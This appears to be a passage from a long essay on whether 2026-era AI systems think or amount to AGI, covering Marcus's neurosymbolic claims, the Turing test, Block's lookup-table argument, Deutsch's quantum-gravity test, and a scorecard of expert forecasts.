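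A worst-case proof shows that no method works quickly on every version of a problem, but it is little guide to the versions people actually face. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is as hard as anything in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Because van Rooij's theorem is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complicated, this success can't refute it, and the theorem can't show that any particular system is a decoy.

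### Marcus and Claude Code

By 2026 the leading systems were writing programs and using software to check their proofs, and Marcus took this as confirmation that he had been right. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a 3,167-line component made up largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once, and calls it a "massive vindication for me personally".

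Infobae quotes him as saying in a November interview that companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023, but nobody wants to admit it. He blames the egos of people who bet everything on networks and investors' preference for a simple story. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Patel in February that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and length of training.

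Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than a language model. Its harness has over 500,000 lines, and one study estimated that 98.4% of them are infrastructure around the simple loop of commands and results. But the line count is misleading, because the model's knowledge is in its weights. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that an expert system's rules contained the specialist's knowledge, whereas a modern harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. Until 2025 the columnist's team wrote rules for every case, because a model left alone for ten steps would go off track. So the reasoning has been moving from written rules into the network, the opposite of what Marcus recommended.

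Hybrid systems still win some direct comparisons. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University study in which robots solved a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best robot model built on a language model. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. It also used far less energy. This is good evidence for using a planner on a robot that stacks blocks, but a puzzle with a few exact rules is ideal for a symbolic planner, and these robot models are much weaker at reasoning than the best language models.

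Results in mathematics suggest the opposite. At least at the International Mathematical Olympiad, language models that reason in words have overtaken hybrid systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score there, 28 points out of 42, with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two specialized theorem provers that Marcus counts as neurosymbolic. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* notes that a year later Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal score, working entirely in natural language. In 2026 several general models got full marks.

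The famous proofs of 2026 are harder to classify, because they were checked by Lean, which is about as purely symbolic as a program can be. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, said the model could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no generality outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the architecture, the failure rate or whether the model went back and forth with Lean while it worked. A model that finds a proof first and translates it into Lean afterwards depends on symbols much less than one that relies on Lean to reject thousands of bad guesses. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing looks more like the first case, because the model wrote the Lean version a day after finding the proof.

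Defenders of networks accept that symbols are useful. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that programs and formal notation are tools that networks learn to use, as people do, and that mathematical thinking involves much more than manipulating symbols. A person who does long division on paper also follows symbolic rules, but we don't conclude that their brain has a separate symbolic part. Sutton goes further. According to Scientific American, he told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to symbols that people design, so his objection doesn't obviously apply to a program that a model writes for itself.

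Marcus predicted that networks would need symbolic tools to reason reliably, and the most successful systems do use them. But I think it matters more that the networks themselves wrote the most impressive symbols in those systems, such as Astra's programs for an unfamiliar maze or the 76,000 lines of the shortened Riemann proof. Anyone who believes that networks can't represent general rules has to explain how they can write programs and proofs like these.

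Belle and Marcus (2026) call the neuro-symbolic approach a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, and Marcus includes Code Interpreter, the feature that has let ChatGPT run programs since 2023. If a language model with ordinary programming tools counts, then the part he said was missing really was missing but was easy to add, and almost everyone now agrees with him. He doesn't think it is enough for AGI, though. In a 2020 article he called hybrid systems only the first of four steps, followed by large stores of knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world, and he says the other three are still to come.

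## Whether performance can settle the question

Marcus and his opponents mostly agree about what the models did in 2026. They disagree about what it shows, and so do Deutsch and OpenAI. More successes won't end either argument unless people can say beforehand what a machine's behaviour would reveal about whether it thinks.

### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing pointed out that we already judge other people by their behaviour, since we can't feel their thoughts but politely assume they have them.

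Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to Johnson, who writes for the university. The judges had to choose between the model and a real person, so they were right only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They must have relied on signs of humanity that the model produces more convincingly than people do. The researchers had told the model to play a young person who used slang. Without those instructions, judges took it for the human only 36% of the time.

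Marcus gives the imitation game little weight. In *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, he points out that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, beat GPT-3.5 in an earlier trial. ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions, so a game it does well at partly tests how easily people are fooled.

### A reply for every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without thinking. Programmers write a sensible reply to everything a judge might type first, then to everything the judge might type next, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in this enormous table and prints the stored reply. It might discuss Shakespeare brilliantly, but the intelligence would be the programmers'. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces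 its answers as well as how good they are.

Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn:

| Length of conversation | Replies the table needs |
|---|---|
| 1 exchange | 1,000 |
| 3 exchanges | 1 billion |
| 10 exchanges | 10^30 |
| 27 exchanges | 10^81, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe |

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says the size of the lookup table doesn't matter. He is right if the question is what intelligence means. If intelligence meant good conversation, a large enough lookup table would be intelligent, and it plainly isn't.

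But the size of the lookup table matters to anyone who wants to know how a real machine works. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If each reply takes 100 bytes, a table of that size can cover only three exchanges. A model that still makes sense after thirty exchanges can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must be working out its replies somehow. It might still use cruder shortcuts than people do, such as finding the most similar example it has seen and adapting it.

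Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being bigger than the universe. His argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Whose knowledge is it?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch objects to Turing's game because a machine's output doesn't show who created the knowledge in it. If a chatbot tells a good joke that a programmer typed in, the humor is the programmer's. You could check for this by reading an old chatbot's code, but for a language model you would have to search trillions of words of training text, and even that would leave out what people taught it afterwards. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), the theoretical physicist Hontas Farmer describes doing such teaching for leading AI laboratories, including training models to reason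 through physics problems.

Maudlin makes a similar point about fruit. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. You couldn't if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake apples.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system can think, and that a thinking system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If an unthinking system would pass 30% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate to 43%, and a failure should lower it to about 3%. But if the developers have trained the system so heavily for the test that it would pass 90% of the time even without thinking, your estimate should stay at 20% whether it passes or fails. A critic who dismisses a model's successes because of such training therefore can't use its failures on the same test as evidence that it doesn't think.

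### Quantum gravity by GPT-8

In September 2025, Deutsch accepted a test that seems to rely on output. On the 24th, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was collecting an award at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Its head, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by having Deutsch, its author, join live from Oxford. Business Insider, which Axel Springer owns, reported the conversation, and Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* summarizes that report.

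Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did it, which problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*). Asked whether this would make it an AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

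Some reports shortened the test to solving the problem and explaining the reasoning. They left out the requirement that the model choose the problem for its own reasons, which is probably the part Deutsch cares about most, because he says today's AI can't do that.

His answer is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Sana podcast in an interview published that month. Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* quotes him as saying that the sign of AGI "wouldn't be in the machine" but would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, which programmers could then use to build an AGI. Altman's story doesn't require such a theory, since GPT-8 might come out of the same training as its predecessors and surprise everyone.

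Deutsch can reconcile the two. He objects to testing a thinker as engineers test software, by fixing the correct output in advance. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". On this view, the new theory and its history would need an explanation, and the best one might be that GPT-8 had created the theory. He reasons the same way about the Neanderthals, whose thinking he infers from their tools. But then a machine's work can be evidence of thinking before anybody understands how the machine thinks, so he can't also hold that the sign of thinking will never be in the machine.

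Investigators would also need to check the story, because a language model is trained on many scientists' memoirs and could easily invent a moving account of its struggle to understand gravity. They would need records of what people had suggested to the model, why it started work and which ideas it tried.

An article in Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. The objection matters if AGI means performance across tasks, but it doesn't affect Deutsch's view, because he thinks anything that can create explanations can in principle create them about any subject.

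### How the test might go in practice

Physicists would also have to decide whether the model had succeeded. Farmer points out that physicists test theories against nature and never prove them as mathematicians prove theorems. General relativity explained a known anomaly of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a prediction. Under the theory, the Sun should bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919. Several theories of quantum gravity already exist, but physicists lack an experiment to choose between them.

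Altman's test may be stricter than necessary in requiring the theory to be right. Newton's theory of gravity turned out to be wrong in places, but nobody concludes from this that Newton couldn't think. A brilliant new theory could likewise show that a machine creates explanations, even if an experiment later refuted the theory. Requiring the theory to be right mainly keeps judges from accepting nonsense that sounds impressive.

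On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and an employee of OpenAI, published a paper in which he claimed to have found a quantum theory of gravity. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that he had worked intensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and that Altman congratulated him. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper contained work that would once have taken years, but Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, called it useless nonsense and a publicity stunt.

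The most detailed criticism came from Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*. He thinks the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The paper's general approach, which starts with a classical theory and turns its variables into quantum ones, ran into severe problems in the 1980s. Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles and check whether the paper overcame them. They found 21. The paper solved a minor one, sidestepped seven, relied on assumptions to get past six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim expects more false alarms, because physics has nothing like Lean to reject a bad argument automatically.

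Even a correct version of the paper would have failed Altman's test, because a person chose the problem and guided the work. Astra is much better at calculations that someone has already set up. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, collected unpublished research problems that would take a leading expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra solved nearly 90% of them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total rose to 49 out of 50 after Raju and his colleagues found mistakes in some of the human solutions.

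Hassabis has suggested a test that would better address whose knowledge a model is using. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory couldn't be in the training data, and experiments have already confirmed it. But much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data. The testers, who would know the answer, would also have to avoid hinting at it.

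### The argument that AGI is already here

Four researchers think the evidence is already sufficient. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made their case in the journal Nature in February 2026. Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives their title as *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

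1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of mental ability, and ordinary people set the standard for "enough".
2. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has, and it doesn't have to work the way a human mind does.
3. We recognize it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines by the same standard.
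4. Language models show enough breadth and depth.

They conclude that language models have general intelligence. To support the fourth premise, they describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as winning Olympiad medals, and revolutionary science. They thought models had reached the first two, and that the third was more than we ask of people. The proofs of 2026 have strengthened this premise, at least in mathematics.

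Maudlin disagrees with the third premise. He says that when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that a human brain produced that behaviour, and that this knowledge is relevant evidence, not a bias against machines. The commentary could accept this and still argue that models have now done enough to make up for the difference. But deciding how much is enough takes judgement, so the evidence is less "clear" than the title says.

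The first premise assumes a definition of intelligence. The commentary accepts that today's models "do not form independent goals", but says that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. One reader of Daily Nous complained that this dismisses a serious position, that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Deutsch holds that position, so the commentary agrees with him about what today's models lack but defines intelligence differently.

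It also disagrees with Chollet, whose definition makes a system less intelligent if it learns slowly. It argues that slow learning doesn't make a system less intelligent, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is just as good as one who needed a single year.

Another reader noticed that the commentary begins with the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later treats the demand for a body as a human prejudice. But the definition already uses humans as the measure. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, similarly criticizes it for shifting between "general intelligence" and "AGI". The commentary makes a reasonable case that language models are generally intelligent in one ordinary sense, but it does little to show whether they are independent thinkers.

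### Behaving as if

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticizes the commentary for relying on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so he considers it circular to use that text as proof of thought. He would say that passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law.

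Salvaggio makes an exception for computer code. Because code either runs or doesn't, he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can program from one that can. The same must be true of mathematics. If a machine produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts, it has proved the hypothesis. Salvaggio's circularity argument works well for conversation, where the model imitates the signs that people look for, but badly for work that software can check.

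He could accept this and say that the machine proves theorems without understanding them. He describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, including an impulse to produce doubt and resolve it. He is sure that no current system has this state, but he gives no way to check. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that the common dismissal of language models as "just next-token predictors" needs more justification. Pretraining rewards predicting tokens, but this alone doesn't tell us what happens inside the model when it predicts them.

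In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro says that people tend to concede that an unfamiliar creature has done something clever and then redescribe it as mere imitation. He says they have also done this to humans from groups they looked down on. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston, had to publish her 1773 book with a statement from 18 prominent men that she had written it. But her doubters had only prejudice to go on, whereas we know that developers train language models to imitate. Gilestro's pattern is a reason to be suspicious when people dismiss something as mere imitation, but it doesn't show that every imitator thinks.

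### Moving the goalposts

A new test for thinking is sometimes justified after a machine passes the old one, though defenders of AI often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever this happens. A person who thought that only a general thinker could play great chess, and then learned how Deep Blue did it, had good reason to look for a better sign of thinking, and could do so without changing their view of what thinking is.

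Performance can refute a sceptic's claim that machines will never do something. William Dembski, best known as an advocate of intelligent design, had thought that inference to the best explanation was "forever beyond the reach" of AI. He withdrew this claim in Mind Matters (2023) after GPT-4 did well at choosing the better of two explanations, although colleagues told him that the task wasn't a full example of such inference.

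Pinker admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do were wrong, but he still held that general intelligence is an incoherent goal. He could reasonably keep that view because it never depended on the networks being weak.

Deutsch has said that he used to think a computer would have to be an AGI to hold an open-ended conversation, but that ChatGPT can converse without being one. He attributes this to the vast amount of human knowledge in its training. He has kept his theory but no longer treats conversation as a test for AGI. Because the theory led him to a false expectation, it should lose at least a little credibility.

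Enthusiasts also change the definition of AGI, usually to one that is easier to meet. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that definitions of AGI once included physical skills. When robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, the definition narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. His example was an agent that creates a short-lived app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

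Some enthusiasts want a harder test. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed replacing Turing's game with a challenge in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing and selling a product. According to Fortune (2023), this would measure the ability to set goals, but Suleyman has already given the AI its main goal of making the money.

### Who has predicted well

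Predictions with dates are harder to adjust afterwards. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that AGI could come "as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if models couldn't do things beyond human ability by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in 2026 that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and would handle almost any intellectual task on a computer (R&D World).

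| When | Who | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | By about 2000, judges would identify the machine no more than 70% of the time | True about 25 years late |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer | Within 20 years, machines would do any work a man can do | Wrong |
| Before ChatGPT | Deutsch | Only an AGI could hold an open-ended conversation | Wrong, as he accepts |
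| 2021 | Dembski | AI would never infer the best explanation | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| 2022 | LeCun | No model trained on text would learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong |
| 2024 | Amodei | AGI as early as 2026 | Not if AGI must replace most remote workers |
| 2025 | Altman | By 2030, models would do things people can't | Already true in mathematics |
| 2026 | Brockman | AGI within a couple of years | Open |

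This isn't a fair sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes. Benjamin Todd took a more systematic approach in October 2026, scoring 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

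So anyone who expected AI to stall should take the companies' forecasts more seriously. But Todd scored things that people can count, such as revenue and test results, and Deutsch could have predicted all of those numbers correctly while still denying that the models think.

### What the experts expect

The survey that sceptics cite most often is from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, there were 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

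The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, with no definition of how much a method could change before it stopped being current. Since then, companies have added far more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory. A respondent who answered "unlikely" could count these as the new ideas that had to be added to scaling, while one who answered "likely" could count them as more of the same. The survey also came before nearly all the results that have since changed people's minds, including Patel's. At most, it shows that in early 2025 a large majority of a mostly academic group believed something like the missing-part claim. It doesn't support Deutsch's stronger claim, because respondents weren't asked whether current AI was progress towards an independent thinker.

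Some well-informed people still expect the full automation of work to take a long time. In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. His doubts about a runaway acceleration are about how fast AI will progress, so he could be right about 2040 even if current AI is not a dead end.

### What would change their minds

Some sceptics have said what performance would persuade them. Deutsch has named quantum gravity as his test, and Chollet will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In 2014 Marcus proposed a Comprehension Challenge, in which a program would watch an unfamiliar television show or video and answer questions about it. Astra does far worse than people on questions about photographs and silent videos, which suggests that such a challenge would still be hard.

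In December 2024, Marcus also made a cash bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Models now seem capable of both. Other tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little human help, would need human judges.

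A reader on Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him that a machine was intelligent. He said that output alone could not. In his view, a study of how a model works out its answers could be stronger evidence than a proof of another famous theorem.

Enthusiasts have also made some claims that could be proved wrong. Brockman will be wrong if models in 2029 still can't do most intellectual work on a computer. If OpenAI's pretraining loss falls as far as Pachocki expects but its models become only slightly more useful, the case for scaling will be much weaker.
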